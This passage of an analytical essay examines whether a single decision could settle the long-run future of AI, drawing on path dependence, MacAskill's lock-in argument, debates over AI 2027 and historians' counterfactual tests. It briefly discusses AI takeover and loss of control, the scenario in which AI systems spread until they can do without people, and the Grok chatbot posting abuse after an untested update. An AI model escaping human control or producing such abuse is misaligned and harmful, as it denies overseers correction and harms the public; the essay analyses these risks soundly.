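In this version of the model, until lock-in, each adoption of A raises its chance of winning by 1/22, or about 4.5 percentage points, whether it comes first or last. The person who takes A's lead from ten to eleven seems to have made the decisive choice only because that adoption raises the chance from about 95 per cent to 100.

Arthur also showed that people can lock in the worse technology. In one of his examples, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, but B improves faster with use. The first person sensibly chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, so everyone after that chooses A too. After fifty adoptions, A is worth 15 to the next person, while B would have been worth 19 if everyone had chosen it instead.

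Capoccia and Kelemen object that such models leave out power. Arthur illustrated lock-in with an island where drivers have no rule about which side to drive on. Small accidents, such as dogs running into the road, give one side a lead, and soon everyone drives on that side. In much of Europe, however, governments chose the side. Paris adopted a rule to keep right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the rule to Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and other countries.

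Pólya's urn can represent power by letting some people add many balls at once. Adding fifty red balls at the very start raises red's expected final share from 50 to 98 per cent, but adding them when the urn already holds 5,000 of each colour raises it by only a quarter of a percentage point. So for a committee's vote to settle the future, the committee needs a lot of power relative to everything people have already built, and needs it early.

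### The dispute over QWERTY

The economic historian Paul David gave path dependence its most famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The QWERTY keyboard dates from the typewriters Remington began selling in the 1870s, and its designers arranged the letters partly to keep the type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout they were most likely to find in an office, and offices bought the machines typists knew how to use. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments which found that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Hardly anyone switched, and David concluded that the market had locked in the wrong keyboard.

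In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence for Dvorak's layout. They found serious flaws in the Navy's study and signs that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had been involved in it. A 1956 study for the US General Services Administration retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout and then compared them with QWERTY typists who also received extra training. The QWERTY typists improved more. Later research gave Dvorak's layout an advantage of a few per cent at most. QWERTY had also faced serious competition in its early years, when rival manufacturers entered their machines in public typing contests.

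Liebowitz and Margolis also objected more generally that if a different technology were much better, someone could make money by helping people switch to it. A company whose typists could learn a far faster keyboard in ten days would pay for the training. In a 1995 article, they accepted that small early events often determine which of several good options people adopt, and that people sometimes regret a choice they couldn't have known was bad. But they denied that markets often stay stuck with an option that people know is worse and could profitably replace.

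Their evidence seriously weakens the claim that QWERTY is a harmful mistake. It does less to weaken the claim that QWERTY is an accident of history, since billions of people still use a layout that suited a mechanical typewriter. Together, the two sides' arguments suggest that lock-in is most likely to last where little is at stake. People tolerate QWERTY because an ideal keyboard would save them very little time, but they would gain more by abandoning an arrangement that did more harm.

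Governments can also overturn a standard that individuals could never abandon on their own. Swedes drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the country switched to the right, twelve years after 83 per cent of voters rejected the change in a referendum. A bad choice about AI would be permanent only if something stopped people from acting on their reasons to reverse it. Extinction would do that, and so might a regime that nobody could resist.

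### Large change without a juncture

Some political scientists think this approach exaggerates founding moments. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) argue that institutions often change completely without any dramatic break. People add new rules alongside the old ones (layering) or turn old rules to new purposes (conversion). Sometimes people leave a rule alone, but its effects change because the world around it has changed (drift).

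Thelen's best-known example is German vocational training. In 1897, the imperial government gave organisations of craftsmen the power to supervise apprenticeships, hoping to strengthen small independent workshops as a conservative counterweight to the socialist labour movement. Over the following decades, large industrial firms demanded a similar system for their own workers, and the unions it was meant to counter became some of its strongest supporters. By the late twentieth century, they were helping to run it. The system lasted through two lost wars, a revolution and the Nazi dictatorship, all of which look like critical junctures, but most of its transformation happened between them.

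Capoccia concedes that if institutions usually develop like this, there is little reason to study their founding in detail. He also reviews work by Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo on countries where governments often ignore or replace formal rules. People there don't expect a new rule to last, so they don't invest in it, and it stays easy to overturn. Winning a crucial vote may then change little, because another fight over the same question will soon follow. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is only weeks old when it votes, and an institution that new would ordinarily have trouble making anything permanent.

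Gradual change and critical junctures are compatible, since an institution can begin in a crisis and then drift far from what its founders intended. But research on gradual change suggests that AI scenarios that depend on a vote leave out another possibility. Companies and governments could hand control to AI systems one task at a time, each for a sensible reason, without a committee ever voting on whether to give up control.

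### MacAskill on persistence

In all these cases, people could eventually leave an arrangement or change it from within. Its founders died, lost power or could not control how later generations used their rules. William MacAskill, who argued in 2022 that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, thinks advanced AI could remove these limits. He makes the case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

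MacAskill was answering the objection that nothing we do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will matter in the very distant future, because later events will wash out its effects. An effect is a counterexample only if it could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, and predictably raises or lowers how good we should expect that future to be.

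History so far has been full of upheaval, but MacAskill argues that this is weak evidence about whether upheaval will continue. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably until it stops in one slot. He expects upheaval to decrease because people will gain technologies that let them control the future more precisely, and fewer surprises will disrupt their plans.

MacAskill's main example of control is a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. A dominant government could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it authority over the machines that police and defend the country. The government would store copies in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. Whenever newer systems took over some of the work, officials could load the original AGI and have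 it check that its successors still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on the American constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

Such a system would prevent the kind of gradual change that Thelen described. The officials who wrote the German law of 1897 could not stop unions from using it for a different purpose, but an AGI that still acted on those officials' intentions and controlled the police could have.

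MacAskill describes other ways for early choices to persist. Rulers might live forever, design the values of the beings that come after them, or alter their own minds so that they could never change their views. Once people had invented nearly everything possible, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, whoever settles it first might keep it indefinitely.

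A group would not need all this technology at the outset. MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The idea depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If each stage carries a 10 per cent risk, the government has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or about ten thousand years, and that chance falls towards zero as the stages continue. If the risk halves at every stage, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. Many regimes have entrenched themselves for a decade or two, but none has reduced its risks so steadily for long.

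MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a short summary of the essay, he put the chance that an intelligence explosion (a period when AI drives extremely fast progress in AI itself) will begin within ten years at over one in three. In the essay, he estimates that the variance in the future's possible value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. The first draw in Pólya's urn has an effect of that size, but MacAskill's estimate covers everything that happens in a hundred years, so it does not support the idea that one month, or one vote, will settle the future.

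### Objections to MacAskill's argument

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book, Hanson pointed out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not age either, but it still changes and decays. MacAskill's later essay has a partial answer, because people can check a stored copy of an AGI against the original, but nobody can check a company against its founder that way. Even a perfect copy would have to apply old instructions to situations its makers never imagined, and courts' readings of old constitutions show how much can change in the process.

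Another objection concerns who would set up such a system. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, noted that a paper MacAskill relied on assumed an agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers, which Schliesser thought utopian. He also complained that MacAskill had offered no measure of how open to change our time is. The argument in the 2025 essay no longer depends on worldwide agreement, because one country could win a decisive lead, or several could each entrench their own systems behind strong defences. But MacAskill still has no measure of openness, so it is hard to test whether our century is as unusual as he thinks.

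Distance may also make settlements less uniform. One reader of the summary objected that messages between star systems would take years to arrive, so the settlements' cultures would diverge however they began. Each settlement could carry its own copy of the enforcing AGI, but the copies would face different problems and could not communicate quickly. The objection is weaker against MacAskill's point about ownership, since settlements could become very different and still belong to the heirs of whoever arrived first.

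*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series that includes the 2025 essay, grants that some effects could last but questions whether anyone can tell if they would be good. Immortal rulers might entrench their mistakes or have time to learn from them. This is a serious gap in MacAskill's argument, although some cases are easier to judge than others. He argues, for example, that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than most to be cruel, which is a fair reason to expect a permanent dictatorship to go badly.

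Attempts to avoid lock-in could also cause it. In his 2022 book, MacAskill proposed a long period of reflection, during which humanity would debate its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replied that an authority strong enough to enforce such a pause worldwide would also be strong enough to make its own values permanent. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* carries the same risk, because the vote for caution leads to a world government backed by a superintelligence.

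## The case that advanced AI breaks with past patterns

Few votes in history have settled the long-run future on their own. But the people involved all thought at human speed, eventually died, and could not make copies of themselves. Advanced AI could remove those limits, which would make the past a poor guide to how much one decision can do.

Technology has created a new kind of decision before. No war on record by 1940 had involved a single order that could kill tens of millions of people within an hour. By 1965, the American and Soviet leaders could both give such an order. A decisive moment in AI is therefore possible even if earlier history had none, but anyone who expects one still has to explain what would produce it. Writers on AI have proposed several mechanisms, but each supports only part of a scenario that hinges on one decision.

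### AI that speeds up AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Few technologies can do anything like this. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* whether AI will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until most people had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because people kept finding new uses for electric power and the microscope because it helped scientists make further discoveries. Unlike a microscope, AI might design better versions of itself.

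How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work it leaves undone. Suppose a project takes ten months. If AI does half the work instantly, the project still takes five months, so research is only twice as fast. If AI does 90 per cent, research is ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent it is a hundred times as fast. Progress could therefore look fairly ordinary until AI does nearly everything, and then accelerate abruptly. The remaining work may include things that software cannot speed up, such as building chips or waiting for an experiment to finish.

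Acceleration of this kind supports the claim about a short window, because people would have to make choices in months that they could once have made over a decade. It does not show that one choice would outweigh the others, since ten years of progress in one year could bring ten years' worth of decisions. Speed alone also does not put those decisions in the hands of one committee.

The evidence that this loop has begun is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress, a finding the news site Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The new model,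 Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, calling it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that the company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

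Both statements can be true. A company can release models more often without its best model improving faster. AI can also contribute a great deal to progress without raising the overall rate, if the problems are getting harder too. Both statements came from a company with reasons to reassure regulators and impress investors, but the October one deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend. As of early December 2026, the public evidence from Google DeepMind shows AI doing a lot of the work of AI research, but not yet a runaway acceleration.

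### A lead that grows

A small group can make the decisive choice alone only if its project is well ahead of the others. Faster progress could turn a short lead in time into a large lead in quality. Suppose two companies are two months apart and the measured quality of their systems doubles every year. The leader's system is then about 12 per cent better. If quality doubles every month instead, the same two months make it four times as good. If the better system also speeds up its owner's research more than the rival's system does, the gap in months also grows.

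Earlier leads in weapons did not compound like this. Atomic bombs did not help anyone design better ones, and the Soviet Union soon caught up with the United States. An AI company's lead might be harder to close, although its technology might also be easier to steal, since a trained model is a file of numbers. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal one of OpenBrain's earlier models, which is partly why DeepCent is only two months behind.

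A committee that votes to slow down also gives up its lead. If a rival is two months behind, a three-month pause leaves the rival in front, and the vote may change little except which company takes the risk. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that the belief in a decisive lead makes this problem worse. It cites the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superhuman intelligence first because the advantage would be so great. If enough powerful competitors think this way, they will all hurry, and a committee that wants to stop will have less freedom to do so. The mechanism therefore makes it more plausible that one group will hold the choice, but only if its lead is long enough to survive a pause, and it gives no reason to expect the group's choice to last.

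### Copies that share their faults

Each human expert takes decades to train, but a company that has trained one AI system can run as many copies as its computers can handle. A single decision about how to train the system, or whether to use it, therefore affects every copy, which makes it easier to believe that the decision would change the outcome.

The copies also share the original's flaws. Suppose ten inspectors check a plan independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the inspectors are ten copies of one AI system with the same blind spot, the chance could be close to 10 per cent. An organisation staffed by copies could also lose some protection that human differences provide, since one officer may refuse an order that another would carry out.

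However, a company can also withdraw every copy at once. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to critics of *AI 2027*, describes an untested update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The updated chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours before the company took it down, and it was soon back in use. A bad decision can therefore spread quickly through a copied system, but the system's owners can also undo it quickly while they still control the system.

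### Outcomes that nobody can reverse

The permanent effects of a choice have to come from something else, such as extinction or MacAskill's constitution enforced by an AGI. The fact that no earlier choice wiped out humanity is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only look back on a past that somebody survived. This problem does not apply to permanent regimes, since they would have left survivors to describe them, and so far every regime that tried to last forever has fallen or changed.

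If people ever permanently lose control of AI, the important mistakes may have come years before the last day on which they could have kept it. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the adopter who completes the lock-in adds no more to the winner's chances than the first adopter did.

None of these mechanisms supports the claim about foresight, because a writer could be right about all of them and still not know which month will matter. The window in *AI 2027* lasts about four months, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, three of its writers, have moved their forecasts by years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports when each thought there was an even chance of having AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything. In April 2025 their dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively, and by November they were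 2030, 2035 and 2033.

### Simon on sudden change

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, gives a different reason to think the past may not help. *The Transformation of Historical Time* (Simon 2019) distinguishes two ways of imagining change. In processual change, something that already exists, such as a nation or humanity, develops in stages out of its own past. Simon follows the German historian Reinhart Koselleck in tracing this idea of history to between 1750 and 1850. In what Simon calls evental change, a sudden event creates something new that did not grow out of earlier conditions.

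Simon's favourite example of evental change is the technological singularity, the creation of an intelligence greater than ours, with consequences humans cannot understand. He argues that since the Second World War, Western societies have increasingly expected technology to bring this kind of change, and have less often expected the future to unfold in stages. Both expectations are still common, and people often mix them. He thinks we may be living through a shift in the meaning of "history" as large as the one Koselleck described.

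*(The Impossibility of) Acting Upon a Story That We Can Believe* (Simon, 2018) argues that the futures people now expect from technology are believable but "defy story form" because nothing in the past leads up to them. Marxists, by contrast, had a story that led from the past, through the present, to a communist society. The story made that future believable, and the hope of reaching it gave people a reason to act. People can still act on a future that has no such story, but they mostly try to prevent the worst outcome instead of working towards the best.

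If Simon is right, a historian who asks which past event a superintelligence would resemble is asking about a kind of change that nobody expects. But Simon is describing what people expect, and he says he does not endorse the views he discusses. Many people could expect a sudden break and be wrong, so his argument is not evidence for any of the five claims.

*AI 2027* also fits Simon's account only in part. Kokotajlo and colleagues tell their story month by month, with each AI system growing out of the last. The AI Futures Project says its model of progress contains no discontinuities, and compares the expected growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but far too steep to ski down. A historian could narrate that kind of change without new tools. Simon's description better suits the later part of the scenario, where Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that they cannot predict what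 a superintelligence would do.

### The burden of argument

The expectation of a sudden break predates the Second World War. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams based a general law of acceleration on the repeated doubling of coal output. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini place Adams among the forerunners of today's "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society. They argue that transformationalists and sceptics disagree more about how history works than about the technology.

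Fisher and Severini argue that every forecast of transformative AI depends on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence can exist and we could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether new ideas will keep arriving faster than the obstacles to using them. In their view, nobody can prove the answers scientifically, and anyone who thinks transformative AI is coming soon has to defend a contestable position on all three. They call this a high burden of argument, and higher still for anyone who says the transformation is certain.

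On the third question, they cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that research productivity is halving about every 13 years. Steady progress would then require doubling research effort in the same time. This counts against assuming that past growth will continue, but it also shows why copying AI researchers matters so much to the other side's argument. A company that could double its number of capable AI researchers every year would more than make up for the decline.

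Sceptics have to make assumptions too. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has long criticised predictions of endless exponential growth, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini point out that the American figure is now around 92 per cent.

Their objection is strongest against people who call the transformation inevitable, but a scenario that hinges on one decision requires a much weaker claim. An AI system that can do research would speed up research whether or not philosophers agreed to call it intelligent, and a burst of rapid progress could create a decisive moment even if it ended after three years. Someone who gives such a burst a one-in-five chance has good reason to prepare for it, but should not treat the vote that follows in the scenario as a prediction, because each further step needs its own support.

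### Slow diffusion and the reply to it

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have large but gradual effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and predict that its main economic effects will take decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work.

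Electricity in factories is the standard example of a new technology that was slow to raise productivity. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, decades after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and redesigned their floors. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the productivity gains from steam also came late, only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine.

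In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long chain of causes lies between a new AI capability and its effects on society, which gives people many opportunities to intervene. This challenges scenarios that hinge on one decision, because it implies that no short period decides everything and that people can correct a bad choice before its effects become permanent.

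The AI Futures Project replied that the fastest adopters, not the slowest, set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve an official diagnostic tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT themselves. The Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors said they used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The figures are so far apart that the surveys must have measured different things, and neither establishes how much doctors rely on AI.

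Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish giving people access to a capability from getting them to use it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of free users and 7 per cent of paying users used them on a given day, according to figures quoted by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. This is good evidence that people can ignore a better tool for a long time. But a single product change then removed much of the barrier: Narayanan and Kapoor report that use rose dramatically after OpenAI began choosing the model for users automatically.

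The more important part of the AI Futures Project's reply is that AI companies have few rules to follow, are skilled with AI, and already use their latest models in their own research. If self-improvement happens inside a company, it does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better software design cannot remove obstacles outside the software, such as the need to learn from real use. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could test them on roads, while the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing itself. The AI Futures Project responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less experience.

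The two groups found more agreement than they expected in their joint statement of November 2025. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best humans can, and that AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed such a system within the next decade. They also agreed that a rapid, secret jump in capabilities inside a company would be dangerous. They still disagree about whether a company could build such a system mostly in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would take long interaction with the real world, though they concede that recursive self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

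In *AI 2027*, a committee votes on the use of Agent-4 inside OpenBrain, where slow diffusion of AI through the economy would offer little protection. But in the scenario's race ending, the AI systems still need about two years to spread through the government, the armed forces and industry before they can do without people. If that took twenty years, the committee's vote would be one of many chances to stop them.

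## How historians test a claim that one event was decisive

To decide whether an event settled an outcome or was only one of many chances to change it, historians have to judge what would probably have happened without the event. Some consider this essential to explaining anything, while others consider it a waste of time.

### The counterfactual inside a causal claim

Saying that the Sarajevo assassination caused the First World War implies that without it the war would not have happened, or would at least have been less likely. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, call the stronger claim a necessary condition counterfactual and point out that historians often make such claims through metaphors. Calling the assassination a spark implies that war would not have broken out at that moment without it, and calling Europe a powder keg implies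 that the same spark would have done little harm elsewhere.

Many things happen before a war without causing it. Virmajoki (2024) argues in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* that historians need counterfactuals to tell causes from mere predecessors. One of his examples is the British astronomer Arthur Eddington, who observed starlight bending around the sun during the eclipse of 1919, as Einstein's theory predicted. Eddington was a Quaker who wanted to reconcile British and German scientists after the war. If his religion helps to explain the observation, the observation would probably have come later without it. That depends on whether other astronomers were interested in making it. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, had already pointed out in 1917 that the eclipse would be an unusually good opportunity to test the prediction, so Eddington's faith may have mattered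 less than it seems.

### Ferguson, Evans and Sunstein

For much of the twentieth century, prominent thinkers told historians not to ask what would have happened if an event had gone differently. *Counterfactuals and Causal Explanation in Historiography* (Seppälä, 2012) quotes the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce, who thought the word "if" had no place in history, and the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who wanted historians to ask only what the evidence obliges them to conclude happened. E. H. Carr dismissed might-have-beens as a parlour game. Yet Carr's own history of Soviet Russia treats Stalin as having diverted the revolution, which makes sense only if socialism would have developed differently without him.

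The historian Niall Ferguson made counterfactual history more respectable with *Virtual History* (1997), a collection of essays by professional historians. In the introduction, he attacked historical determinism and argued that historians should examine only those alternatives that documents from the time show "contemporaries actually considered". This rule excludes fantasies and guards against hindsight bias.

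Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy who contributed a chapter to Goertz and Levy's book, finds Ferguson's rule too restrictive. People often fail to notice options that were open to them, and a historian who wants to explain a disaster has good reason to examine those too. The rule also handles accidents badly. The wrong turn that the archduke's car took in Sarajevo was a mistake nobody had debated, so the rule would exclude the most famous counterfactual of 1914, in which the car doesn't take that turn. It would allow a counterfactual with much the same effect, in which the archduke leaves the city after a first attempt on his life that morning, because members of his party urged him to do so.

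Passing Ferguson's test does not make the rest of a counterfactual plausible. British neutrality in 1914 passes because the cabinet seriously considered staying out of the war. Ferguson argued that, with Britain neutral, Germany would have won a limited war and organised the continent into something not wholly unlike today's European Union, perhaps sparing the world Hitler and the Holocaust. Richard Evans, a British historian of Germany, replied that there is no evidence Germany would have wanted less if Britain had stayed neutral. In September 1914 the German government drew up a list of very large territorial and economic demands. Ferguson noted that Britain had already joined the war by then, but that hardly shows that Germany would have demanded less if Britain had stayed out.

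In *Altered Pasts* (2014), Evans argued more broadly that once a writer has changed one event, little evidence constrains what comes next, and each further "what if" is less constrained than the one before. Writers can then steer the story towards the world they would have preferred. Evans also complained that counterfactual history brings back an old-fashioned history of kings and battles, because a different general or bullet is easier to imagine than a different economy. In his view, this gives individual politicians an imaginary power to overturn the massive forces they faced.

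In *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, a review of Evans's book in The New Republic, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein agrees that many counterfactual histories are worthless. Some get the historical facts wrong, some rely on wildly elaborate chains of events, and others change so much that nobody can say what would follow, as when someone asks how Hitler would have done with mobile phones. But Sunstein thinks Evans has no good answer to counterfactuals that avoid these faults. For example, President Obama pushed for health care reform in 2010 against the reported advice of his vice president and chief of staff, and it is reasonable to ask what would have happened if he had listened to them.

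Sunstein's main objection is that Evans uses counterfactuals himself. Evans wrote that the storm troopers' escalating violence was the key factor in the Nazis' rise, which implies the Nazis might have failed without it. He also suggested that if General Schleicher, the last chancellor before Hitler, had manoeuvred more skilfully, an army man might have ended up running Germany. Evans says historians usually protect themselves with the word "probably", but Sunstein replies that adding the word doesn't stop a claim from being a counterfactual.

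Sunstein is right that historians cannot explain anything without counterfactuals, but a causal claim requires only a short one. To say that storm troopers' violence brought Hitler to power, a historian has to judge whether he would have become chancellor without it, but does not have to describe what Germany would have been like in 1950. Sunstein's reply therefore does not answer Evans's objection to long counterfactual chains, which applies directly to any story in which one vote determines what happens over the next several years.

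### The working tests

In the 1990s, a group of political scientists tried to replace general arguments for and against counterfactuals with ways to tell good counterfactuals from bad ones. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria, which come down to five questions.

- What exactly is the change, and what outcome is supposed to follow?
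- Is the change as small as possible, so that it rewrites little of the history before it?
- Can the change coexist with everything the argument holds fixed?
- Does each link fit well-established theories and statistical patterns?
- If the reasoning is right, what else should be true that someone could check?

Writers often make the mistake of changing one event while holding fixed others that might also have changed. For example, the claim that Richard Nixon would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 instead of blockading the island, had he won the very close American election of 1960, assumes that the missiles would still have been there. Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, which makes the bombing plausible, but he might also have sent enough troops to the Bay of Pigs in 1961 to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Soviet Union would then have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

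The American political scientist Richard Ned Lebow added that an event was more contingent if many different small changes would have prevented it, if those changes could have come shortly beforehand, and if no other route led to the same result. He says historians should also look for what he calls second-order counterfactuals, later developments that would have brought history back to its old course. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that with better luck the Spanish Armada could have landed an army and conquered England in 1588. But they expect that England would soon have freed itself, because Philip II's heir was much less capable and his empire was already overstretched.

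Lebow illustrates the weakness of long chains with a deliberately far-fetched claim that neither the Second World War nor the Holocaust would have happened if Mozart had lived to 65. An older Mozart would have had to invent a new style, other artists would have had to follow it, and Romanticism would have had to lose influence, weakening nationalism as a result. If each step has an even chance, a chain of five steps has a probability of about 3 per cent, and a chain of eight about 0.4 per cent. A low figure for one chain does not prove that the outcome itself was unlikely, because other routes might lead to the same peaceful outcome.

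Schroeder doubts that even careful rules solve the problem. He argues that an important change affects too many other things for anyone to calculate the results, while a change small enough to calculate usually explains little. He prefers to look for the counterfactuals already present in history, in the choices people faced and in the assumptions of historians who explain those choices. His argument is a good reason to trust a counterfactual more for the weeks after a change than for the decades after.

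### July 1914, step by step

Historians have used these tests most thoroughly on the outbreak of the First World War. Goertz and Levy's book includes a long argument by Lebow that the war was highly contingent, and replies from people who disagree.

On the morning of 28 June 1914, one of a group of young conspirators threw a grenade at Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car in Sarajevo. It bounced off the folded roof and wounded two officers in the car behind. After a reception at the city hall, the archduke insisted on visiting one of the wounded men in hospital. General Oskar Potiorek, the governor, recommended a new route straight along the river, but the lead car turned into Franz Josef Street by mistake and the archduke's driver followed. Potiorek told him to stop and back up. The car halted in front of Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife at point-blank range.

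Lebow imagines the cars keeping to the route along the river, which is about as small as a change can be and comes only moments before the shots. Several other changes would also have prevented the assassination. Franz Ferdinand could have heeded repeated warnings and cancelled the visit, the authorities could have taken security more seriously, or Princip could have obeyed an order from Belgrade to call off the attack. By Lebow's standards, the assassination was therefore very contingent.

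Princip's encounter with Franz Ferdinand was less of a coincidence than it sounds. Lebow describes Princip lamenting his failure in a bar in one passage and standing at the intersection in another. The original published route went up Franz Josef Street, which is probably why Princip was there. A plot with several armed men along a published route had a fair chance of success, even if the killing itself depended on a wrong turn.

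The next step is to say whether the change would have prevented a war that summer or any great European war in the following years. The case for the first is strong. Franz Ferdinand was the most powerful opponent of war in Vienna, because he expected an attack on Serbia to bring in Russia and destroy one or both empires. Austria-Hungary had considered attacking Serbia three times in 1912 and 1913 and had decided against it each time. In June 1914 its foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, was starting a diplomatic campaign in the Balkans, with no talk of war. With the archduke alive, the same people would probably have decided against an attack again.

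A failed attack might still have caused a crisis, since the grenade had already wounded two officers. The historian Samuel Williamson considers a harder case, in which the conspirators kill Potiorek instead of the archduke. He thinks Vienna would still have responded differently than it did. Potiorek belonged to the war party, and Franz Ferdinand would have joined the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, in urging restraint. The two men were normally opponents, so their agreement would have carried unusual weight with the emperor.

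Lebow argues that several conditions had to coincide for the assassination to lead to a general war. He traces them through three largely independent chains of events.

- German generals feared that Russia's new railways and larger army would make a war on two fronts unwinnable by 1916 or 1917.
- Austria-Hungary felt threatened by Serbia, which had doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars.
- Russia had backed down over Bosnia in 1909, and its leaders had resolved not to do so again.

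Lebow thinks that if Austrian and German fears had peaked even two years apart, the two governments would not have acted together. He also argues that no ordinary provocation would have been enough. The killing of Franz Ferdinand outraged both emperors and removed the main advocate of peace in Vienna. It persuaded Austrian leaders that they had to respond with force, and may have changed the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg's mind about risking war. It also let German leaders tell themselves that others were responsible, and helped Bethmann Hollweg win the support of the Social Democrats, without which he would not have fought.

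Lebow carefully explains how the war began, but his account is weaker as proof that nothing else could have started one. The effects he lists all came from the assassination, so they are not separate chance events. A different crisis might also have persuaded the same leaders by different means.

Historians test that possibility last, by considering whether later events would have produced a similar outcome anyway. The British historian F. H. Hinsley insisted that if Sarajevo had not led to a great war, another crisis would have done so before long. Jack Levy, one of the book's editors, accepts most of Lebow's account but draws the opposite conclusion. Germany's leaders knew that their chance of winning would soon disappear, so Levy thinks they would have found another pretext before 1917. The political scientist William Thompson adds that Europe had so many connected rivalries that any single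 trigger mattered less.

Schroeder agrees that the events of the summer of 1914 were full of chance, but he thinks war had become unavoidable. He compares Europe to someone driving an old car with faulty brakes and steering down a mountain road. The driver could avoid a crash by making many right decisions in time. In his view, the steps needed to preserve peace were still physically possible, but Europe's leaders could no longer seriously consider them.

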